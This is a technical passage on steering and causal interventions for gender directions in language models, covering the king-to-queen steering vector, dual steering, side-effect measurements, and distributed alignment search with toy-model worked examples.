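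Their other finding fits the theory better than they suggest. Differences between word vectors for a concept lay mostly along directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions from the model's internal activations lay mostly along directions in which it varies little. Multiplying a word direction by the inverse covariance produces the same shift, because it divides each component by its variance. In the second toy model, 72% of the squared length of gender's word direction lies along the direction of greatest variance, compared with 5% for the converted direction, (1, −1). The match is only suggestive, because the activations came from words the model had just read, while Theorem 3.2 concerns the word it is about to predict.

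## Adding a gender vector to turn king into queen

Multiplying gender's word direction by the inverse covariance of the word vectors gives a vector, λ̄, that should change gender and leave language alone. An experimenter can try it out by replacing the context vector λ with λ + αλ̄ just before the softmax, where the number α sets the strength of the steering. (In the definition of a concept direction, α stood for the length of a pair's difference. Here it always means the strength.)

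### Why the log-odds rise in a straight line

Theorem 2.5 of Park, Choe and Veitch predicts the result. As α grows, *queen* gains on *king*, while the log-odds between the two values of any causally separable concept, such as English and French, stay constant. The proof is short because the normaliser cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (λ + αλ̄)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

= λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) + α λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

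The first term is the log-odds before steering, and the second is α times a fixed number. That number is positive because λ̄ has a positive dot product with gender's word direction, and *queen* minus *king* lies along that direction. For *roi* against *king*, the fixed number is λ̄·(γ(roi) − γ(king)), which is zero, so the log-odds don't depend on α. The positive and zero values both follow from the two conditions on a clean pair of prompts, since λ̄ is the direction in which the context vectors of such a pair differ.

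In the toy model, λ̄ is (1, 0), so the log-odds of *queen* against *king* after "He" are −2 + 2α.

When log-odds are plotted against the amount of the vector added, the evidence for the theory is in the slopes, which should be positive for *queen* against *king* and zero for *roi* against *king*. A straight line is not evidence, because softmax produces one for any added vector and any two words. The slope for *queen* against *king*, λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), doesn't depend on the context embedding λ, so a given vector raises these log-odds by the same amount after "Long live the" as after "The lion is the".

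### Fifteen contexts and one shift

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theorem on LLaMA-2 with their 15 contexts that should end in *king*, adding λ̄ with α rising from 0 to 0.4. For each context they plotted the log-odds of *queen* against *king* and, to check an off-target concept, of *King* against *king*. The gender vector raised only the log-odds of *queen*, and the lower⇒upper case vector raised only those of *King*. The French⇒Spanish vector, which should affect neither, hardly changed either.

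The French⇒Spanish vector is a useful control because it shows that a vector built the same way need not disturb the choice between *king* and *queen*. The 15 contexts add less evidence than they seem to, because the shift doesn't depend on the context. All 15 had to move by the same amount in the same direction, and only their starting points could differ. So the plot contains two measurements for each vector, and anyone could compute both from the stored word vectors without running the model on any text. For the gender vector, the first is α times how far *queen* minus *king* extends along the gender direction, which is what the projection test measures. The second is α times the causal inner product between gender and one capitalisation pair.

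The steering test may also be partly circular. In the projection test, Park, Choe and Veitch left each pair out of the average they compared it with. But their formula for the steering vector uses the average over all 11 gender pairs, so if *king* and *queen* are on the list, they helped build the vector used to turn one into the other. The steering test also used only one pair of words, in 15 contexts, and testing 15 pairs in one context would have been harder.

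### The most probable words

Unlike these shifts, probabilities depend on the context, so the more informative results are three lists of LLaMA-2's five most probable next words as the gender vector gets stronger. "Blank" means a token with no letters.

| α | "Long live the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | "The prince matured and eventually became the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen, blank | king, monarch, member, her, person | king, em, leader, r, King |
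| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King, blank | king, monarch, her, member, person | king, em, r, leader, head |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen, blank, lady, king | her, monarch, member, woman, queen | em, r, leader, king, queen |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women | woman, queen, her, monarch, member | queen, em, r, leader, woman |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women | woman, queen, female, her, member | queen, woman, lady, wife, em |

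After "Long live the", the experiment works as hoped. One spelling of *queen* takes first place at α = 0.1, and *king* has left the list by 0.3. But *Queen* is more probable than *queen* at 0 and 0.1, and less probable from 0.2 onwards. Theorem 2.5 requires the log-odds of upper against lower case to stay constant for the female words as well as the male ones, so the gender vector has some effect on capitalisation that the check on *King* against *king* did not show. The lists give only ranks, so the effect may be small. Its size is the same in every context.

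For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", adding the gender vector makes *woman* the most probable next word and *queen* the second. An ideal gender change would give *queen* the probability *king* had, and *woman* the probability *man* had. Before steering, *king* was the most probable word and *man* was not in the top five, so *queen* should rank above *woman* unless the original probabilities were nearly equal. The vector has probably also moved some probability from words for royalty to words for women in general.

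Park, Choe and Veitch count *her* as a word that reflects the change of gender. But it already ranked fourth without steering, and the pronoun makes no sense after "usually a". It is more likely the first piece of *hereditary*. The token has the same word vector in both uses, so a push towards the female pronoun also makes "a hereditary monarch" more probable. That would explain why *her* ranks first at α = 0.2, ahead of *woman* and *queen*.

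The third context also produces word fragments. Park, Choe and Veitch explain that "em" and "r" begin words such as *emperor*, *ruler* and *royal*. "Em" also begins *empress*, so it is a weak sign of gender. It ranks first at α = 0.2, where *king* is falling and *queen* has not yet risen far. At α = 0.4 the list includes *wife*, which is female but not a ruler's title.

Predicting *queen* also contradicts the text when the prompt is about a prince, or when it marks the ruler as male in another way, as in "He wore a crown, signifying he was the". With strong enough steering, the model prefers *queen* to *king* even in these contexts. This is a fair test of whether the vector controls the last step of the computation, because the vector has to overcome clear evidence in the prompt. But the result is a poor guide to what the model would predict about a woman, since a text about a woman would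 have said "she".

### Log-odds are not probabilities

Two years after the king and queen paper appeared at a conference, its three authors and Todd Nief criticised this way of measuring in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They object that "logit differences are not probabilities" (this text calls logit differences log-odds). The log-odds of a few chosen pairs can stay constant while the probabilities change a great deal, and equal shifts in log-odds don't produce equal shifts in probability.

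The toy model with *monarch* (0, 0) as its fifth word illustrates both points. Start from the "He" vector, (−1, −1), and add α times (1, 0):

| α | Context vector | king | queen | French words | monarch | Log-odds of roi against king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | 0.604 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.222 | −2 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.083 | 0.306 | −2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.082 | 0.604 | 0.093 | 0.222 | −2 |
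| 4 | (3, −1) | 0.002 | 0.842 | 0.114 | 0.042 | −2 |

Adding the gender vector changes the probability of the gender-neutral word *monarch*, which rises from 0.222 to 0.306 at the halfway point, returns to 0.222, and falls to 0.042 if the experimenter adds more of the vector. The log-odds of French against English stay constant. *Monarch* gets a larger share in the middle because the paired words have their lowest combined score there, where neither gender is favoured. The probability ends at exactly 0.222 only if the experimenter stops at the mirror image of the starting point, and Theorem 2.5 does not specify where to stop.

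LLaMA-2's lists change in a similar way. In the monarchy context, *monarch* and *member* are second and third at α = 0.2, and *monarch* is out of the top five by 0.4. "Em" ranks highest at 0.2 in the prince context, as does the blank after "Long live the". We can't tell from ranks whether these tokens gained probability or *king* merely lost it, but the pattern is what we would expect from the toy model.

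To check for this side effect, one has to look at the probability of *monarch* itself, because no pair of words provides a simple log-odds check. Even a clean change of gender should raise the log-odds of *monarch* against *king*, since *monarch* keeps its probability while *king* loses most of its own.

### Steering the expected word vector

Park and colleagues propose a method, dual steering, to keep neutral words where they are. They begin with a linear probe, a vector β that reads the concept from the context:

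P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b),

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability and b is a constant. In the toy model, the female share of the gendered words is σ(2λ₁), with λ₁ the first number of the context vector, so β is (2, 0).

The common way to steer is to add β to λ. But a probe, like a word direction, belongs with the word vectors and not with the context vectors. Park and colleagues therefore add it to the expected word vector, the average of all the word vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

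φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

Dual steering looks for the context vector λₜ at which φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ, where λ₀ is the starting vector.

The two-number toy model is too small to show the benefit because *monarch* always scores halfway between *king* and *queen*. When those two have equal scores, *monarch* must have the same score. Real models have thousands of numbers per vector. We can add a third number to every vector in the toy model, 1 for *monarch* and 0 for the other words and for the "He" and "She" contexts, without changing any probabilities. The probe becomes (2, 0, 0), and the expected word vector after "He" is (−0.592, 0.185, 0.222). Its first number is the probability of the female words minus that of the male words, its second is twice the probability of French, and its third is the probability of *monarch*. Adding a multiple of β changes only the first number, so the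 probabilities of French and *monarch* must stay the same.

| Position | Context vector | king | queen | monarch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | (−1, −1, 0) | 0.604 | 0.082 | 0.222 |
| Halfway, ordinary steering | (0, −1, 0) | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Halfway, dual steering | (0, −1, −0.43) | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.222 |
| "She" | (1, −1, 0) | 0.082 | 0.604 | 0.222 |

Finding the context vector that has a given expected word vector takes many small steps. When λ changes by a small amount Δλ, the expected word vector changes by about Cov[γ | λ] Δλ. Here Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word counted in proportion to its current probability. To move the expected word vector by a small amount ε along β, the experimenter solves

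Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ,

adds Δλ to λ, recomputes the covariance and repeats. After "He" in the toy model, the solution is proportional to (1, 0, −0.76). For every unit that dual steering adds to the gender number, it takes 0.76 off the third number, which stops *monarch* from rising. The correction shrinks to nothing at the halfway point and then reverses, so the path ends at the "She" vector.

The gender vector λ̄ came from nearly the same calculation. It is also a word direction multiplied by an inverse covariance, but that covariance weights every word equally. The two covariances are equal at λ = 0, where the model gives every word the same probability. Ordinary steering with λ̄ therefore takes the first step that dual steering would take from λ = 0, and continues in that direction whatever the model is currently predicting.

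Sometimes the small-step equation has no solution. The expected word vector is a weighted average of word vectors, so it can never leave the region that they enclose. If a model gives practically all its probability to *father* and *uncle*, its likely words don't vary in gender, and no small change in λ moves the average towards *mother*. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant ρ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and take a step of fixed length η:

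(Cov[γ | λ] + ρI) v = β, then λ ← λ + η v/‖v‖.

The constant ρ hardly matters when the likely words already vary in gender. Otherwise, the step first spreads the probability over more words, and once *mother* has a little probability, the covariance includes the difference between *mother* and *father*. Park and colleagues set ρ to 0.005. Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so they calculated the covariance from the 20,000 most probable ones at each step.

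### What the guarantee assumes

By Theorem 3.1, dual steering finds the context vector whose predictions are closest to the original ones among all those with the same probe reading, β·λ = c. The theorem measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a word's original and new probabilities, weighted by the original ones. It is zero when the predictions haven't changed. At the closest vector λ̂, the divergence has zero slope in every direction that keeps β·λ fixed, so its gradient is parallel to β. The gradient is φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀), which gives φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ, the equation that dual steering solves.

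This first half needs only that a closest vector exists. The second half adds that both the original distribution and those being compared are concept-factorizable, meaning that the gender balance is the same in every pair. The divergence then splits into two parts:

(original probability of all paired words) × (change in the concept distribution) + (change in the off-target distribution).

If the probe is exact, vectors with the same probe reading have the same concept distribution. The first part of the divergence is then the same for all of them, so the closest vector is the one that changes the off-target distribution least. Ordinary steering minimises the divergence in the reverse direction, where the first part depends on the probability of the paired words after steering. Moving probability from paired to neutral words reduces that part, which is why *monarch* gains probability.

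The exact probe is the most demanding assumption because it must hold for every context vector, including those that no text produces. Park and colleagues found that it fails. On the dual steering paths, the target concept was typically less probable than in ordinary test contexts with the same probe reading. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and the argument for using the method on a real model depends on experiments.

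### Verbs and photographs

None of those experiments concerns gender. Park and colleagues use *male* and *female* as an illustration, with the context "He is my", and suggest building a direction from "he is the" and "she is the". They steered the language model Gemma-3-4B between verb forms (such as *maintain* to *maintains*) and from English to French, using more than 300 word pairs and contexts from a large collection of web text. They also used MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, and applied softmax to a set of images instead of words. With this model they changed colours and shapes in synthetic pictures, and objects in photographs, such as carrots to broccoli.

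Three measures capture the side effects of steering. The total probability of all the paired words should stay constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering should stay near zero. The third measure is how much the off-target items change rank, with more weight on those that were more probable before steering. In the toy model, ordinary steering lowers the total probability from 0.778 to 0.694 at the halfway point and raises the divergence to 0.018. The rank change stays at zero, because the English pair, *monarch* and the French pair keep their order. Dual steering leaves all three measures unchanged.

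Dual steering was better on all three measures in the main comparisons. In one context, about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and", the likely next words are *maintain* or *operate*. Ordinary steering towards the third-person forms gave substantial probability to the unrelated word *to* along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly to *maintains* and *operates*. With the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, ordinary steering ranked a picture of a cat and a dog first for part of the path.

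Ordinary steering sometimes did as well on the first two measures. Park and colleagues built their directions from average differences between either context vectors or expected word vectors. With directions built from context vectors, ordinary steering kept the total for the paired words steady for several concepts and changed the off-target distribution little, though the ranks could still shift. The gender vector λ̄ is by definition a difference between context vectors, so steering with it should give similar results. But this is only a guess, because the paper's comparison doesn't include a vector made with the inverse covariance of the vocabulary.

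Ordinary steering also does well when nearly all the probability is on paired words from the start, because little probability is left for neutral words to gain. "Long live the" is close to this case, with four spellings of *king* and *queen* at the top. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top five words include *monarch*, *member* and *person*, and the steered lists are messier. The criticism from 2026 therefore matters most for prompts where a gender-neutral word would fit.

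### Steering in the middle layers

In practice, people usually steer models by adding a vector to a middle layer, where the result is much less predictable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, with a separate set of multiple-choice questions for each. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference between the layer-13 vectors for answers that showed it and answers that did not. They then added this average at the same layer while the model answered new questions, and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer that matched the behaviour.

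The average effect was positive, but the log-odds moved the wrong way for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. This could not happen if the vector were added at the final layer, where it would shift the log-odds between two given words by the same amount in every context. When the vector is added in the middle of the network, the remaining layers process the result together with the rest of the text, so the same addition can have opposite effects on different questions.

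Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (a 2026 thesis) found the same, and also that the poorly aligned behaviours stay unreliable when the prompts used to build the vector change. The difference vectors for LLaMA-2's gender pairs are aligned far better than chance but are not parallel, which suggests that gender would be steerable with some exceptions. However, that alignment is between word vectors, whereas Braun and colleagues measured alignment in layer 13. They also found that vectors built from the same questions with different prompt formats performed about equally well, even though the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A vector that changes a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the model's direction for it.

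In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured off-target changes on a larger scale. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or refusal, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

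At the final layer, the gender vector's effect on a language pair must have the same sign as the language vector's effect on a gender pair, because both depend on the same causal inner product. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that had a significant effect in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this, since its value is the same in either order. The best measure they tried explained 23% of the variation in the side effects. Whitened similarity did best for the two Gemma models and the ordinary cosine for Qwen. Whole behaviours are looser concepts than gender, but the result is a reason not to assume that right angles measured between word vectors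 also hold in the middle layers.

Prompting is a strong competitor to all of these methods. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the target concept, how fluent it was and how well it addressed the instruction. The table gives changes relative to the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model for English instructions. "Average difference" is the method most similar to the gender vector. A-PSR learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token.

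| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

When Yang and colleagues combined 11 measures of side effects, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage, in both sizes of model. For most methods, the damage grew with the strength. Putting "she" in the prompt is therefore a better way to get a model to write about a queen. Adding a vector is useful for testing whether a direction computed from word pairs controls the choice between *king* and *queen*.

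## Swapping gender inside the network

The theorems about gender's direction cover only the last layer, which feeds directly into the softmax. Lee and colleagues therefore object when papers cite these theorems to justify reading or adding directions in the middle layers.

The gap is a problem because experiments tend to find the clearest directions in layers where the theory doesn't apply. In one study of behaviours such as refusal and flattery, both probes and steering worked best at the 15th of a model's 28 layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. A probe's accuracy can't show whether later layers use a concept, but an interchange intervention tests this directly by copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another.

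### One swap, step by step

The base sentence is "He is the monarch" and the source sentence is "She is the monarch." The experimenter runs the model on the source and saves one vector, such as the one at the word "the" after the tenth layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the base, replaces the vector at the same word and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves from *king* towards *queen*, the copied vector carried gender in a form that the later layers respond to.

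We know the result of a swap in advance at the two ends of the network. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the pronoun, so copying the pronoun's vector is the same as changing the prompt, and copying any other vector does nothing. After the last layer, only the vector at the last position affects the output, and copying it turns the "He" run's output into the "She" run's. In between, the gender information has to move from the pronoun to the last position, and swaps at many layers and positions can trace its route.

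*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, includes such maps for Pythia, a family of open models trained for research. In one task, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with *any*, whereas the same sentence beginning with "The" needs *some*. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the effect of "No" moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to the main verb in the later ones. Swapping only at the last word would have missed most of this.

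### Which word counts as right

The counterfactual pair determines the correct output of a swap. The model predicts *king* on the base, and the list of pairs gives *queen* as its female counterpart, so the swap should produce *queen*.

A pair of sentences makes a better test when the source differs from the base in more than gender. Suppose the base is "Il est le monarque" and the source is "She is the monarch". The right answer is *reine*, because the gender should come from the source and the language from the base. Copying the whole vector at the last layer would fail because it would produce *queen*, the model's own prediction for the source. With two English sentences, the same copy would pass, so the test could not distinguish swapping gender from swapping everything.

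Arora and colleagues score a swap by how far it moves the log-odds of the source's word against the base's. In the toy model, a perfect swap from "She" into "He" scores 4. Another common score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes to the right counterpart. Accuracy counts a log-odds move from −2 to −0.1 as a failure and one from −0.1 to 0.1 as a success, so it can hide where a concept builds up gradually. Neither score covers the rest of the vocabulary, so one also has to check the log-odds of *roi* against *king* and the probability of *monarch*, as with steering.

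### A nurse, a man and GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to gender in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using a method from the study of medical treatments. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. In Vig and colleagues' analysis, parts of the network take the place of the aspirin.

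In their example, GPT-2 gives *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so the odds of *he* against *she* are about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, and the odds are 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the odds, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. The log-odds rise from −2.0 to 2.6.

To measure the indirect effect of one part of the network, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives that part the value it has when the prompt contains "man". This is an interchange intervention. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter puts "man" in the prompt and holds the part at its "nurse" value. If the part carries all the gender information, the indirect effect equals the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

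Vig and colleagues ran this on 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. With random weights, the small version had a total effect of only 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

They first swapped neurons, meaning single numbers in the vector at the profession word. In the small model, swapping about 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as swapping all of them. More than half of that 4% came from the word's input vector or the first layer. The input was bound to have a large effect, because overwriting the whole input vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the prompt. The smaller rise in the middle layers, which did not appear in the network with random weights, is better evidence about processing.

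The experiment on attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions, used a different kind of sentence, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and swapped how much each head attended to each earlier word. In the small model, swapping 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of swapping all of them, and the first six heads their search picked were in layers 4 and 5 of 12.

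The heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, but the neurons' did not. In the small model, the neurons' individual effects summed to 4.0, against 112.3 when all were swapped together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap comes from measuring odds instead of log-odds. Two neurons that each double the odds have an effect of 1 each, but together they quadruple the odds, which is an effect of 3.

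A more serious problem is that replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the job as well as changing the gender, so the two are not a counterfactual pair. The equivalent edit for our example would replace "monarch" with "man", after which neither *king* nor *queen* is a likely word. The total effect therefore mixes a stereotype about nurses with the plain meaning of "man". When Vig and colleagues used "person" and *they* instead, the effect was much smaller (7.5 in the small model), and in GPT-2 medium it was spread evenly over the layers. They take this as a sign that the model had no distinct representation of a gender-neutral person.

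### Pushing a vector across a boundary

A swap takes its new value from a second sentence. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues instead computed the new value from the old one. They tested BERT, a Google model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence, on examples such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The correct verb is *is*, which agrees with "skater" because the blank lies outside the clause "the officers love". If BERT represented the blank as inside the clause, it should choose *are*, to agree with "officers".

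Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They found eight, each defining a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with directions at right angles to one another. To move a word inside the clause, they flipped the sign of its component along each direction where it fell on the outside, multiplied all eight components by 4, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. In the toy model, the same procedure applied to gender would turn the "He" vector (−1, −1) into (4, −1). No pronoun in the toy model produces a vector like that, whereas a swap from the "She" run uses a value that the model does produce.

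Considering only *is* and *are*, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8% before the intervention. Shifting the blank's representation toward the inside of the clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points. Shifting it further outside lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little error to correct. In sentences where BERT had initially preferred the wrong verb, shifting it outside lowered the probability by up to 16 points.

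These effects on the verb appeared only in the middle layers, roughly the fifth to the eighth of 12, although the classifiers could detect the clause in every layer. As controls, eight random directions produced small changes with no sensible pattern, and pushing made no significant difference in sentences where both nouns had the same number, so the clause could not affect the verb. Directions learnt from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly.

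The null results in the other layers are weaker evidence than the positive ones. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their classifiers are linear but the later layers are nonlinear, so BERT might use information about the clause in a form that their intervention did not alter.

### Learning which direction to swap

A classifier finds the direction that best tells two kinds of sentence apart. Distributed alignment search looks directly for the direction that, once swapped, changes the output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the operation for a base vector **b** and a source vector **s**: replace the part of **b** that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part of **s**, and keep everything at right angles to that subspace fixed. For a single direction **a** of length one, this gives

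b′ = b + ((s − b)·a) a.

The experimenter freezes the model's weights and trains only **a**, using gradient descent to make the counterfactual word as probable as possible after the swap. The word pairs therefore serve both to train **a** and to score the swap.

We can illustrate the search by adding a middle layer with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, to the toy model. The layer's values are (−2, 0) after "He is the monarch", (0, 2) after "She is the monarch", (0, −2) after "Il est le monarque" and (2, 0) after "Elle est le monarque". The later layers turn these into the context vector ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2), which for "He" is (−1, −1), as before. The base is "Il", the source is "She", and the right answer is *reine*.

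| Direction swapped | Middle-layer state after the swap | Most probable word | Probability of *reine* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first number | (0, −2) | roi | 0.105 |
| (0, 1), the second number | (0, 2) | queen | 0.105 |
| (1, −1), scaled to length one | (−2, 0) | king | 0.014 |
| (1, 1), scaled to length one | (2, 0) | reine | 0.776 |

Neither number encodes gender by itself, so swapping neurons one at a time, as Vig and colleagues did, would not isolate gender here. Swapping the second number changes gender and language together. Gradient descent would turn **a** towards (1, 1), the only direction along which a swap takes the gender from the source and keeps the language of the base.

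A real model may represent a concept with more than one direction. The general method learns a rotation of the whole space and then swaps the first *k* rotated coordinates. The experimenter can set *k* by hand or, in a variant called Boundless DAS, learn it during training.

### Gender swaps in Pythia and newer models

One CausalGym task is about gender: "John walked because" should continue with *he*, and "Jane walked because" with *she*. For each layer and position, Arora and colleagues learnt a direction from 400 training examples and tested it on 100 separate ones. The table gives the change in log-odds between *he* and *she* at the best position in each layer, averaged over the layers. "Whole vector" means copying everything at that layer and position. Random directions scored 0.05 or less.

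| Parameters | Model picks the right pronoun | Learnt direction | Classifier's direction | Average difference | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 58% | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 70 million | 95% | 3.29 | 2.95 | 1.09 | 2.99 |
| 160 million | 99% | 5.64 | 3.89 | 1.52 | 4.35 |
| 1 billion | 100% | 4.72 | 2.43 | 1.32 | 3.85 |

The smallest model can barely do the task, so a swap can reveal little. In the larger models, a single direction shifts the pronoun log-odds by four or five points, about as much as the full swap in the toy model. The average difference between "he" and "she" sentences, which many people use for steering, does much worse than a learnt direction.

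Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS on six newer models to look for a separate subspace behind each of the three tendencies in their mixture: to follow the attached pronoun, the latest pronoun or the job's stereotype. They chose the method partly because supervised DAS had performed best at locating causal variables in a 2025 benchmark. In one example, the base prompt uses "they" for the technician and "she" for a customer, while the source prompt uses "she" for the technician.

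They found separate subspaces for the attached pronoun, the latest pronoun and the stereotype in every model. At the best layers, interchange accuracies were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 respectively in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model chose among *he*, *she* and *they*, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

Two mechanisms often call for the same pronoun, so a high score does not show that the three subspaces are distinct. Trinley and colleagues therefore tested each learnt subspace, unchanged, on sentences designed to isolate the others. The subspace for the latest pronoun was distinct. In Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.99 on the sentences that isolate recency, while the other two scored 0.26 and 0.14. But the subspaces for the attached pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same sentences. A swap that seems to change the gender stated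 in the text might therefore partly change the stereotype for the job, which is a concern for a word like "monarch".

Removing attention heads supported this division. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 heads that fetch a job together with its pronoun cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 0.07. No small set of heads was responsible for repeating the latest pronoun in that model. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head that repeats the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, which suggests that repetition had been overriding the right answer. Each test used only 50 sentences.

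### A swap that works by the wrong route

In the Pythia table, swapping along the learnt direction moves the billion-parameter model by 4.72, but copying the whole vector moves it by only 3.85. Copying the whole vector also copies the component along that direction, so the rest of the vector must be reducing the effect. Swapping only the one direction leaves the rest of the vector as it was in the base sentence, which creates a combination that neither sentence would produce.

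Makelov and colleagues showed how such a combination can mislead. Suppose that, in another toy model, the vector at the word "is" has two numbers, *u* and *v*. The number *u* is −1 after "He" and 1 after "She", but the later layers ignore it. The number *v* adds 4*v* to the log-odds of *queen* against *king*, but it is 0 in every ordinary sentence. The pronoun affects the output through some other position, not through this vector.

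Swapping *u* alone, swapping *v* alone, or copying the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the direction (1, 1), scaled to length one, does change it. With base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0), the formula gives (0, 1). The difference in *u* has changed *v* from 0 to 1, and the log-odds go from −2 to 2. Distributed alignment search would choose this direction because it rewards any change to the output, and the experimenter would report that the model stores gender at "is".

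Held-out pairs don't catch the error, since every new "he" and "she" sentence has the same two values and the swap works on them too. Comparing the swap along the learnt direction with a swap of the whole vector catches it in this example, because swapping the whole vector has no effect. Another check is to split the learnt direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they read, and to swap each separately. An ignored part is normal in a network that spreads a concept over thousands of numbers. The warning sign is that the part later layers read has nearly the same value in the base and the source, but the swap changes it.

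The Pythia result is less clear than the toy one. Copying the whole vector still moves the pronoun by 3.85, so gender does pass through those places, but the excess of 0.87 is suspect.

Arora and colleagues tested for a related problem, that the search may be powerful enough to produce any output. They repeated the training with arbitrary labels, so that the swap had to produce *dog* where *he* had been right and *give* where *she* had been. Nothing in the model links a man's name to *dog*, so if the search achieves this swap, the effect comes from the search's flexibility. Averaged over all 29 tasks, the learnt directions in the billion-parameter model moved the right words by 10.74, compared with 3.66 for the classifiers. After subtracting the effect on the arbitrary labels, the learnt directions scored 3.34 and the classifiers 4.24. The search even found an effect in untrained networks.

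The gender result held up fairly well under this control. The learnt direction's score fell from 4.72 to 3.66, while the classifier's rose from 2.43 to 3.00. A classifier's score can rise because its swap may move the arbitrary words the wrong way. The control would still miss a dormant direction that affects only *he* and *she*, since it would fail to produce *dog* and so look like a real gender direction.

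A harder test would be to learn the direction from "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", then check whether it also moves *king* to *queen* and *roi* to *reine* at the same layer. New sentences from the same template are a much weaker test, because they differ only in vocabulary.

### Why the map has to be simple

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the space, so it might miss a concept that lies along a curve. Allowing any invertible function would remove that restriction, but Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any algorithm could then be made to fit a network.

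The toy middle layer shows why. Its four sentences have four different states, so a function can act as a lookup table that gives each state any labels we choose. The obvious labels are gender and language, but we could replace gender with a variable M that is 1 for "She is the monarch" and "Il est le monarque" and 0 for the other two. Language and M together also determine the word. For example, English with M = 0 gives *king*, and French with M = 0 gives *reine*. An algorithm that uses language and M therefore matches all the model's predictions without a variable for gender.

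The two algorithms predict different outputs for swaps with "Il est le monarque" as the base and "He is the monarch" as the source. Both sentences are about a man, so swapping gender should leave *roi* in place. Swapping M should give French with M = 0, which is *reine*. The lookup table passes the test for M because it stores the state (2, 0) under those labels and returns it. It passes the test for gender just as easily, so passing isn't evidence for either algorithm.

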